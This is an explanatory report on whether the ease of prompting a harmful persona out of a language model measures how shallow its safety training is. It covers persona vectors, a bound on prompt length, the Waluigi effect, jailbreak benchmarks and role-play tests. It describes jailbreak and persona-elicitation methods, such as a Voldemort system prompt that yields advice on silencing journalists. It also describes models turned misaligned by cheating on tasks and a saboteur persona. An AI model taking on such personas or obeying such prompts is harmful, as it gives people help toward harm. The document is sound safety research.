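# How easily a prompt brings out a harmful persona, as a measure of how shallow safety training is

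## What a persona is and what the proposed measure would measure

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer by default as a helpful assistant. Part of this work, safety training, aims to suppress harmful behaviour, but some prompts still make a safety-trained model answer as a cruel or criminal character. One could measure how much prompting this takes and treat the result as a sign of how thorough the training was. A model that adopts such a character after one sentence would count as more shallowly trained than one that still answers as the assistant after fifty pages. Whether the measure is valid depends on what the model learned before safety training and on what the training then changed.

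### How one character becomes the default

Developers first train a neural network on books, news articles, code and forum threads until it predicts well how a text continues. They call this stage pre-training and its product a base model. People write most of the training text, and much of it is about people, so the network cannot predict it well without some model of what speakers want, know and sound like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a story that a base version of Claude completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story, the network has to keep track of what both people want and what Linda does not know.

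Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that a model learns to imitate. The word has no settled definition, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable one, defining a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across everything a single speaker writes. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same. A persona is thus a consistent pattern of traits, values and manner that a model can express across many questions. Rudeness amounts to a persona if it appears in replies about cookery, tax and grief, but not if it appears in only one reply.

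A base model can act as an assistant when it is given a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and writes the Assistant's next line. An early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the transcript. In post-training, developers train the model further on such dialogues by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), shifting it towards answers that raters prefer (preference optimisation) and rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). The model then plays the helpful Assistant without needing the samples. The proposed measure is how much context a post-trained model needs before it drops this character and takes on a harmful one.

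Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, a theory that pre-training creates a repertoire of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. They don't claim the idea is original; the view of language models as simulators of many characters goes back at least to 2022. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) infers from this theory that a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the Assistant. By the same reasoning, it should also contain the ingredients of much less pleasant characters, and there is no reason to expect that selecting one character removes the others.

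Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its pre-training. At each snapshot they had the model write passages in an evil manner and in a harmless one, averaged its internal activations over each set, and took the difference. Adding this difference, called a persona vector, to the activations while the model writes pushes the text towards the trait. Vectors that worked appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished, post-trained model. For the evil trait, the steering effect dropped mainly at preference optimisation but did not disappear. This is good evidence that safety training left the evil direction in place, but weaker evidence about what prompts can bring out, because adding a vector directly bypasses whatever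 the model does with a user's words.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of personas by having three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and comparing the activations. The activations varied most along a line from Assistant-like roles to fantastical ones, with the default Assistant near the Assistant-like end. The researchers could check the base version of only one model, and its activations varied along nearly the same lines. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of the space of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there.

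Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has its own aims and the Assistant is a mask. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have aims. Between these, post-training might create a crude mechanism that switches between characters.

Some of their observations count against the simplest version of the theory, which holds that a post-trained model still only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a task high on the model's list of preferences and a harmful one at the bottom. The model completed the message with the outcome that favoured the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically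 split about evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time they gave it the opening lines of a document on making anthrax, even though the text contained no Assistant. Post-training may therefore add blocks that apply no matter who is speaking. This complicates the proposed measure, because such a block could make a harmful character hard to bring out without changing the character itself.

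### The argument and its two inferences

The argument for the measure starts from the premise that pre-training gave the model a harmful persona. If safety training had removed it, a short prompt could not bring it back, because a few sentences are too little to teach a character from nothing. A short prompt does bring it back, so the training only suppressed the persona and left it in the weights, the network's learned numbers. The score depends on how much context the persona needs. Less context means higher reachability and, on this argument, shallower training.

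No published paper seems to propose exactly this score, but at least two come close. Wolf and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical bound on the prompt length sufficient to bring out a suppressed behaviour. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as inaccessible when no prompt that asks for it brings it out beyond a set tolerance.

The score assumes that if a prompt easily brings out a harmful persona, the model's safety training is shallow. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a capable model can build a villain from a description without having one stored, as long as it knows what cruelty is and how people talk. It could build a left-handed Victorian lighthouse keeper in much the same way, even if no author had ever written about one. Easy elicitation therefore shows that this knowledge survived the training. Whether that makes the training shallow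 depends on what the training was for, and few developers would want a model that can't write a villain like Iago.

The score also relies on the inference that a persona that is hard to reach has been removed. This inference is even weaker, because a tester tries only some prompts. Li and colleagues edited the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to erase a sycophantic persona, one that agrees with the user regardless of the facts. The edited model scored 99.5 out of 100 for forgetting when testers requested the persona directly. Its forgetting score fell to 75.5 when an attacking model reworded each request five times and the testers kept the most sycophantic answer.

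A model can also resist harmful prompts well when its training is shallow by other measures. Minder and colleagues pre-trained models of 3 billion parameters and inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the documents. Some models saw the reflections throughout pre-training, others only in its last stage. The late group resisted harmful prompts at least as well as the early group. But on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early group did about 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky option, while the late group did no better than models trained without reflections. On a test that used only prompts, the late group would have seemed at least as deeply trained as the early group. The size of the gap may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger, or for free-form answers, since the dilemmas recorded only which of two options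 the model assigned a higher probability.

### Four ways for training to be shallow

Safety training is shallow when it suppresses a behaviour but leaves it cheap to restore. There are at least four routes by which restoring it can be cheap:

- Prior weight: training lowers the probability that the model gives a persona before it reads any context, and enough evidence in the prompt can raise it again. Marks and colleagues discuss this idea as the view that fine-tuning works like conditioning a probability distribution, and find it somewhat too strong.
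- First output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one): training mainly changes how an answer opens, and an answer that opens compliantly tends to continue that way.
- Internal directions: refusals depend on one or a few directions in the activations. When Minder and colleagues removed one such direction, refusals broke down in all their models, while the values trained in from the start held up better.
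- Quickly reversed weights: a little further training undoes the suppression, even when its content is harmless. After 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, the same models went from complying with about 2% of harmful requests on one benchmark to between 20% and 60%.

A prompt test gives direct evidence about prior weight, and about the first tokens to the extent that a prompt can influence how the answer opens. It does not examine internal directions or the effects of later training. A model could resist every prompt in such a test and still stop refusing harmful requests after brief fine-tuning on chemistry data.

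### Knowing a character, playing it, acting on it

When a prompt produces villainous text, the model may only be describing a villain, as in an account of Iago's motives. It may instead be performing the villain as fiction, or its advice and actions may actually have changed. Li and colleagues separate description from the other two cases, since they allow their edited model to describe a persona as long as it no longer answers as one. Performance is harder to distinguish from a real change in conduct, but that distinction matters more for the measure because safety training is aimed mainly at conduct.

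In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues show how far a model's behavior can diverge from what it says about its identity. They turned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, into Lord Voldemort in four ways: with example exchanges in the prompt, with a two-sentence system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), with fine-tuning, and with fine-tuning that takes effect only when certain tags appear. All four versions gave nearly the same reply when asked who they were, but they responded differently when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists. The version built from examples declined in the Assistant's ordinary voice. The tag-dependent version recommended restrictive media laws and national-security charges, the other fine-tuned version suggested looking for compromising material, and the version with the system prompt talked at length about power and turning the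 public against the press.

Berczi and colleagues run 30 test items and have a language model grade the answers, which gives two scores. Questions about identity, including demands to drop the act, are used to measure how deeply the model adopts the persona. Harmful requests and moral questions are used to measure how far its values drift. Most combinations of model, persona and method scored high on adoption and low on drift, and none scored high on drift and low on adoption. Adopting the persona therefore seems necessary for the model's values to drift, but it doesn't reliably predict that they will.

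A measure based only on which persona is speaking would rate all four Voldemorts as equally easy to bring out, even though one of them still refused. Scoring the advice is better, but it requires judging how much the advice would help someone do harm. A menacing speech about power may contain nothing that a would-be censor could use. Accurate instructions are equally harmful whether or not they are written in Voldemort's voice.

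### Attack success rates and judges

These experiments usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests that produce the harmful behaviour, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model that reads the request and the answer and applies a written rubric. A graded score suits personas better than a yes or no. Li and colleagues, for example, have their judge score each answer from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (the persona dominates).

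The rate depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate generally counts goals achieved, such as obtaining a guide to phishing, and that testers allow different numbers of tries per goal. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and the 392 tries that one published comparison allowed, the chance is 98%. The requests can also be poorly chosen. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts that they examined includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

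Judges also make mistakes, and an error rate that varies from system to system can create a difference in safety where none exists. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of requests on which a system misbehaves. A judge that catches a fraction TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless answers will report, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

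Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that both misbehave half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of misbehavior is 46%. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system, the measured rate is 60%. A persona test seems especially prone to this error, since a villain's tone may lead a judge to flag a harmless answer.

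The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when scored by a language model with a rubric. When they read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

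In another experiment, they sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, a hundred times, with no attack and no character to play. The model had refused all of them on a single try. With a hundred answers per request, the rubric judge counted half of the requests as successes, although some of the answers were incoherent. They take this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which is close to what the proposed measure is meant to detect. But repetition alone brought out the behaviour here, so a test of how much context a persona needs has to keep the number of tries fixed as the context grows.

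## What theory predicts about the context needed to bring back a suppressed persona

The number of sentences needed to bring back a suppressed persona means little without a theory of how training should affect that number. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) offers one, called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It treats a language model as a mixture of sources of good and bad text, and calculates how much bad text a prompt must contain before the bad sources dominate the answer.

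### The model as a mixture

A language model gives every string of text a probability, and it learned those probabilities from a vast number of authors. One can sort the authors into two groups by some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the unprompted model's distribution as

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $P_-$ is the distribution of text from the ill-behaved group, $P_+$ is the distribution of the rest, and $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved group's share before the model reads any context. If we treat the group as a persona, $\alpha$ is the prior weight of a harmful persona, but the mathematics doesn't require this, and the group could contain many different personas. In this picture, safety training shrinks $\alpha$.

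A prompt shifts the shares by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating odds on evidence. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved group are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely to come from the ill-behaved group than from the other. One such sentence raises the odds that the prompt comes from the ill-behaved group to one in 10,000, and three bring them to about even. After a fourth, the odds are 100 to 1, with no change to the model's parameters.

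The factor of a hundred corresponds to what Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability, $\beta$. Each new sentence in text generated by $P_-$ has one probability under $P_-$ and another under $P_+$. The average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, known as the KL divergence, must stay above $\beta$ no matter how much text came before. A typical sentence therefore multiplies the odds by at least $e^\beta$, and a factor of a hundred means a $\beta$ of about 4.6.

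### How many sentences are enough

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on the chosen behaviour. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. They assume that the ill-behaved part averages no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Their main theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

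$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed gap between the prompted model's average score and that of the ill-behaved part. It is not the probability that the prompt fails. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two averages can differ by at most a twentieth of the whole scale.

The proof considers text of $n$ sentences drawn from $P_-$. On average, the log-probability of such text is higher under $P_-$ than under the well-behaved part by more than $\beta n$, so at least one such text has a gap this large. Given that text as a prompt, the well-behaved part has a share of at most about $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$. Scores can differ by no more than 2, so the model's average score lies within $2e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$ of the ill-behaved part's average. Requiring this to be smaller than $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives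 the formula, except that Wolf and colleagues use 4 where 2 would be enough.

The required length is finite for every $\alpha$ above zero. Training is unlikely to push $\alpha$ to zero, because the last step of a language model's computation gives every possible token some positive probability. So if the assumptions hold, practically every model has some prompt that brings this persona out, however carefully its developers trained it, and models could differ only in how long that prompt has to be.

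This is consistent with Li and colleagues' idea of an inaccessible persona, because their definition covers only prompts that describe the persona and request it. The prompt in Wolf and colleagues' proof is instead a passage in the persona's own voice, with no request. A model could therefore refuse every request to be sycophantic and still become sycophantic after a few sentences of flattery.

### Why length does not reveal the prior weight

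For the Llama models they studied, Wolf and colleagues put $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. Take two imaginary personas from inside those ranges, with $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| | $\log(1/\alpha)$ | Prior weight $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 20 | about 1 in 500 million | 5 | 4.7 sentences |
| Persona B | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 20 | 1.7 sentences |

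Persona B has a prior weight about 22,000 times smaller, yet its bound on prompt length is much lower. For example, a pirate may be rare in the training text but recognisable from one line, while a subtly dishonest accountant may be far more common but take pages to tell from an honest one. Ranking the two by prompt length would make the accountant look more thoroughly suppressed by training.

The logarithm also makes length a coarse measure of suppression. To lengthen the bound by one sentence, training would have to cut the prior weight by a factor of about 150 for persona A and nearly 500 million for persona B. Two developers could therefore suppress persona B to very different degrees and might still get the same score on a test that counts whole sentences.

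The framework bounds the share of good answers by an S-shaped curve that falls as the prompt grows. The curve's midpoint is $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ and its steepness depends on $\beta$, so a tester who measured both could in principle calculate $\alpha$, if the real model follows the curve closely. But for $\beta$ between 5 and 20, the curve falls from 90% to 10% in less than one sentence, so the tester would have to lengthen the prompt a few words at a time. Averaging over different prompts would also make the fall look more gradual than it is. Bayesian scaling laws apply similar reasoning to prompts made of many examples.

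### The experiment with Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. The stand-in was a copy of the safety-trained Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned on statements showing a bad behaviour such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They prompted the original chat model with ten texts generated by the copy, stopping after each sentence to draw 32 responses. They classified each response by hand from its first sentence alone.

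For disagreeableness, the chat model gave only good responses after one sentence of prompt and turned bad after about three. The ratio $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$, estimated from how quickly the chat model's predictions approached those of the copy, was also 3. So the theory predicted roughly the right prompt length, at least for one model and one behaviour.

The agreement is less impressive given how the prompts were formatted. In the runs that brought out harmful behavior in the chat model, the sentences came with the markers that frame a user's turn in Llama's chat format. In another set of runs, Wolf and colleagues separated the sentences with plain line breaks, and the chat model resisted. They then used the resistant model as $P_+$ and measured a $\beta$ of about 20. But if the copy had been a component of the chat model, with a prior weight in the reported range, a $\beta$ of 20 should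 have brought out the harmful behavior within two sentences. Either the copy was not a component or its weight in this format was far smaller than the estimates suggest. A persona test might therefore give a different result for the same training if only the separators between sentences changed.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B, which produced bad responses after a single sentence. Its distinguishability $\beta$ was surprisingly low, at an estimated 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, both lowers the prior weight of bad behaviour and raises its distinguishability. A plausible reason is that training makes the default persona uniformly polite. A rude sentence then becomes very improbable unless it comes from a different persona, so each one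 shifts the odds further towards that persona.

If the conjecture is right, the proposed measure could miss a large effect of training. For example, if training raised $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 4 to 20 and $\beta$ from 1 to 5, the persona's prior weight would fall by a factor of nearly nine million, but the leading term of the bound, $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$, would stay at four sentences, so the test would show no effect. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, and their evidence for it is thin because it covers only two behaviours in one model family. The base model's prompts also used line breaks while the chat model's used turn markers, so the factor of five may partly reflect the format.

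### Context that pushes the other way

A system prompt that tells the model to be kind and careful is evidence for $P_+$, which the user's text has to outweigh to bring out the harmful persona. Wolf and colleagues write $\beta'$ for the most evidence that a sentence of well-behaved text supplies on average. Each protective sentence then adds about $\beta'/\beta$ sentences to the bound, plus a smaller term for random variation. In their disagreeableness measurements, $\beta'$ was 30 and $\beta$ was 20. At those values, a ten-sentence system prompt would lengthen a guarantee that holds with 90% probability by 19 or 20 sentences. In the experiment, Llama's default system prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

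The model's own replies also count as evidence about which persona is speaking. If a user opens by asking for a racist remark and the model declines, the refusal becomes part of the context and favors a well-behaved persona. The user must then supply enough text to outweigh each reply as well as that persona's original prior weight. A harmful persona should therefore be easier to bring out by pasting ten sentences into one message than by spreading them over ten turns with a live model, even though the user's word count is the same.

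Developers can also sample several answers and show only the best one, but this helps surprisingly little. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds $\log(n)/\beta$ to the bound, which for persona A is less than one sentence even with a hundred samples. All hundred answers will be bad once the prompt has made a good one unlikely enough.

### The Waluigi effect

Wolf and colleagues cite *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, as one inspiration for the mixture. Nardo made the bolder claim that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of the amiable Luigi in the Mario video games.

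Nardo gave three explanations, which he regarded as versions of a single one:

- Rules tend to appear in text near people who break them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had trouble with pink elephants.
- A character takes a lot of information to specify, but its opposite takes little more. Once training has defined what "polite, honest and harmless" means, a prompt only has to reverse the signs.
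- Stories pair heroes with villains who invert their traits, so a description of the hero helps to predict the villain.

The second of these matters most here. It implies that a short prompt may be enough because it can point to a persona that training helped to define, which takes far fewer words than showing how the persona talks. Easy elicitation would then be a by-product of thorough training rather than a sign of shallow training, though the persona could still be harmful.

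Nardo added a conjecture that conversations drift towards the villain even if nobody pushes them that way. A villain can pretend to be a hero, so polite behaviour never rules out a villain, but a single openly villainous line permanently rules out a hero, and given enough time the model will produce one. As evidence, Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which turned hostile in published conversations and did not turn back.

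Commenters objected that this ignores the evidence that builds up in the hero's favour. One gave a toy example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the model initially assigns each character a 50% probability. Each A doubles the odds that the character is Luigi. The chance of seeing a B never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because half the time the character was Luigi all along. Nardo conceded that the objection might well be mathematically correct.

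Others defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model's memory is finite. If it holds only the last ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. If Waluigi says only B from then on, the change is permanent. This is correct, but the wait averages about 2,000 outputs even with so short a memory, and it roughly doubles with each additional output the memory holds. The argument therefore matters very little in practice for a model that can read a whole book at once. Nardo also acknowledged that the drift was not inevitable, since a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

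The claim that training itself strengthens the harmful persona drew a different objection. Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the outputs it produces during training, so a persona that never appears gains nothing from the rewards it would have earned. One commenter asked how a hidden harmful persona could grow stronger relative to an honest one, and the answers were speculative. The most concrete was that one circuit might produce both the good behaviour and its opposite, depending on the sign of an internal signal that stays positive throughout training. Training would then strengthen the circuit without ever testing what it does when the signal is negative.

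Bing's behaviour might have come from poor fine-tuning rather than a Waluigi effect, and ChatGPT seemed to have become harder to subvert with training. More capable models also follow strange prompts better, which could be mistaken for a Waluigi effect. A commenter proposed that Nardo register predictions and then test base and fine-tuned models blind. Wolf and colleagues' comparison is not that test, but it is evidence against the simple version of the claim. The base Llama model misbehaved after one sentence and the chat model after about three, so training had made the bad behaviour harder to bring out. Their results are still consistent with a weaker version, in which each sentence of bad text has more effect after training than before.

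Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved a formal version of the effect. In their model the components multiply instead of adding up. Each outcome has a probability proportional to

$$\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to one. A component that gives an outcome a very low probability can therefore come close to vetoing it. Now raise the weight of a benevolent component while keeping the model's overall output almost the same. Something has to cancel the push, so the theorem says that components opposed to the benevolent one must gain weight, unless others on its side lose some.

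The theorem's result depends almost entirely on the requirement that the output stay nearly the same. Fine-tuning often penalises straying far from the original model, but safety training is meant to change behaviour, and once the permitted change is large enough, the theorem no longer implies that the opposed components must grow. It also has no term for prompt length, so it can't be used to predict how many sentences it takes to bring out a persona. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for parts of a probability model, which need not correspond to any persona or circuit in a trained network.

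### What a measured length would allow one to infer

Wolf and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient prompt length, but a much shorter prompt may also work. Their proof uses typical sentences from the persona, but any text will work if the ill-behaved part of the model assigns it a far higher probability than the well-behaved part does. A famous villain's name might be stronger evidence for the persona than a page of his conversation. Success with a short prompt therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on $\alpha$, because the tester may have found an unusually telling phrase.

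Failure to bring out the persona would be more informative. If no prompt of $n$ sentences works, the theorem implies that the persona's prior weight $\alpha$ is below $(4/\epsilon)e^{-\beta n}$. With $\beta = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ten sentences, $\alpha$ would be under one in $10^{20}$. No tester can try every prompt, but a second theorem covers prompts drawn at random from the ill-behaved part. For persona A, a random prompt of about ten sentences would succeed nine times in ten if the evidence varied little from sentence to sentence. If the evidence varied as much as the highest estimate for the Llama models, the same success rate would take about forty sentences. If a model stayed polite through many samples of forty sentences, either its ill-behaved part would have a much smaller $\alpha$ than persona A, or the model would not be a mixture of the assumed kind.

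Even the claim that every persona is reachable in principle requires that the prompt keep adding evidence for the persona as it gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence added by each sentence can shrink somewhat. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length, the length guaranteed to bring out persona A would grow from 4.7 sentences to about 22. But if it fell faster than in inverse proportion to length, the total evidence would have a ceiling, and the theorem would give no guarantee for a persona with a small enough prior weight. This could happen if the persona had only a few distinctive things to say and after that talked like everybody else.

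The assumption that the model is a mixture is the hardest to check. To support it, Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama models. The classifiers distinguished good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represent the difference, but a model would need to do that to refuse bad requests too, so the result is only weak evidence for a mixture over other designs. One can also divide the same distribution into components in many ways, as a commenter on Nardo's essay pointed out, and each division gives a different $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without an independent reason to prefer one division, "the prior weight of the evil persona" is not a single number that a test could recover.

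The theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly after every prompt, but real personas are less consistent. The Voldemort that Berczi and colleagues built from example exchanges kept the name but refused to help silence journalists. A mixture could still fit this result if the examples had selected a Voldemort who refuses such requests, while another, with a smaller prior weight, would have helped. But then different sentences establish the character and the harmful conduct, so measuring the prompt length needed for the first gives little information about the length needed for the second.

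## How readily models take on harmful characters, asked and unasked

People who want a language model to play a villain usually ask for the character by name. This is easier than writing pages in the villain's voice, like the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof. Role-play tests measure how models respond to such requests, and the better ones check whether the model's advice changes, and not only its name. Models also drop the Assistant persona without being asked, for example in long conversations about grief or machine consciousness.

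### Asking for a villain by name

Personascope, the test by Berczi and colleagues, gives one score for how fully a model adopts a persona and another for how far its values drift towards harm, each from 0 to 1. The four versions of Voldemort in GPT-4.1, which gave nearly identical accounts of who they were, scored as follows:

| Method | Adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
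| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The method that required the fewest resources scored highest on both adoption and drift. This result held with a second judge model, whose adoption scores differed by at most 0.01 and ranked the methods in the same order. It also held across several wordings of the instruction to stay in character, with adoption ranging from 0.91 to 0.99 and drift from 0.56 to 0.66.

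When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort," adoption was still 0.85, but drift fell to 0.18. The name was enough to bring out the character, but most of the harmful conduct depended on a further clause telling the model to answer as he would. Developers train the Assistant to follow such orders, so a high drift score may partly reflect obedience. If so, the fault lies more in how the model weighs instructions against harm than in a stored Voldemort persona that safety training failed to remove.

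Models differ greatly in how readily they take on a harmful character when asked. With a system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an adoption score of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.35. Claude mostly went on answering as the Assistant and rarely refused to say who it was. It identified itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues think the way Anthropic trains Claude's character probably explains its lower scores, but they did not compare the same model with and without that training.

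Claude's personas stayed shallow for all four characters in the study, including Curie, a harmless control. A model that is reluctant to play any other character will also score low for Voldemort, so that score gives little information about how its training dealt with harm in particular. A persona test therefore needs harmless characters to account for a model's general willingness to role-play.

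A model can take on a menacing identity and still behave almost as it did before. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, models that became misaligned after learning to cheat on their tasks started calling themselves Thor, an AI that exposes threats to the AI community. Berczi and colleagues gave one of these models a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. It called itself Thor in all eight samples, but it refused all 40 overtly harmful requests and soon went back to acting like the Assistant. GPT-4o also refused all 40 while speaking as Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt brings out, although it scored 0.81 for adopting that persona.

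These scores are rough because most combinations of model, persona and method had only eight samples per question, though the four Voldemorts had 32. With eight samples, the standard error of a single rate can be as high as 0.18. The gap between Claude and Llama is too wide to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may not be.

The phrasing of the questions made an even larger difference. One item told the tag-dependent Voldemort to step out of character and then asked a leading question. Its score fell from 0.80 to 0.00 when Berczi and colleagues made the question open. Another item, on whether Voldemort explains away knowledge he shouldn't have, fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The headline scores use the open versions. Still, a tester who asked leading questions could report a deep persona where a more careful tester would find none.

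### Whether fine-tuning goes deeper than prompting

One reader of the Personascope post doubted that a system prompt could match fine-tuning, because Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had found a large advantage for fine-tuning in *Open Character Training*. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, from a humorous assistant to a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-looking advice. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its system prompt, and the researchers used preference optimisation to train the small model to favour those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts, some reflecting on its character and others in conversation with itself, and the researchers trained it on these as well.

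To test how well the personas persisted, researchers asked each model 500 questions, adding an instruction to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Personas created only by a system prompt often gave way to the ordinary helpful assistant. Those created by steering the model's activations persisted much better in two of the models but poorly in the third, and fine-tuned personas persisted best on average.

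In a second test, the original model first answered a question as the usual Assistant. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, was 0.95 for two models and 0.86 for the third. Models trained without the self-written texts scored between 0.66 and 0.84. So training on those texts made the persona more robust to an earlier answer in a different voice.

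Model size might explain the conflict, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow a system prompt better than one with 8 billion. The fine-tuning also differed. Maiya and colleagues trained on a character's answers to a wide range of questions, whereas Berczi and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as narrow. A prompt might well change a model more deeply than narrow fine-tuning does, but less deeply than broad fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the conflict. The classifier also recognises a persona by its manner, and a model could keep a saboteur's tone without still giving a saboteur's advice.

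The more important result for the proposed measure is that fine-tuning can change which character a model treats as its real self. In a commercial model, that character is the Assistant. Claude's low scores might therefore reflect how firmly its developer trained the Assistant, and not be evidence of how much of the Voldemort character remains in the model. How easily a prompt brings out a harmful character depends on the default character too, because the prompt has to pull the model away from one and towards the other.

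Maiya and colleagues also found that training a trait made its opposite less common. When asked to choose silently which of two traits to express, a model trained to have a loving persona chose arrogance less often than it had before training. This counts against the simplest form of the Waluigi effect, at least for default behaviour. But the test recorded only what the model chose freely, and a prompt could still easily bring out a trait that the model no longer chooses.

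### Measuring the distance from the Assistant

Answers reveal a persona only indirectly, so Lu and colleagues looked for a measure of it in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, and a judge model discarded the answers that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers to get a vector $\bar h_r$ for each role $r$. They used the same questions, with no role or with a prompt to behave normally, to get a vector $\bar h_A$ for the default Assistant.

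The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the $R$ roles that a model played fully:

$$v = \bar h_A - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \bar h_r.$$

A later answer's position on this axis is $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the answer's average activation and a higher value means more like the Assistant. The axis is similar to the main direction along which the roles differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. This is some evidence that the axis doesn't depend only on which roles Lu and colleagues happened to choose.

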